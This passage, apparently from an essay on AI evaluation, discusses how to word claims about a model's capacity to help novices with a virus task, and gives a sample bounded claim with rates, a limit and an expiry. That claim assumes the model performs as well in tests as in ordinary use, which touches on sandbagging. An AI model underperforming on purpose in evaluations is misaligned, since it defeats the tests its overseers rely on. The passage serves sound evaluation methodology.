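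The wording of the surviving claim should stay close to what the anchors measured. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and a sentence such as "the model cannot help novices build a virus" claims exactly that. For the model at θ = 3.5, with chat-window anchors and a constant shortfall for people who use agents, a defensible central claim would be:

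> We predict that people without laboratory experience who use this model in a chat window will complete the task 18 per cent of the time, against a limit of 27 per cent. We have not tested people who use it through an agent. If an agent adds more than 0.5 logits to their success, they will exceed the limit. We assume that the model performs as well in tests as in ordinary use. This claim lapses after six months, or immediately if the weights become public.
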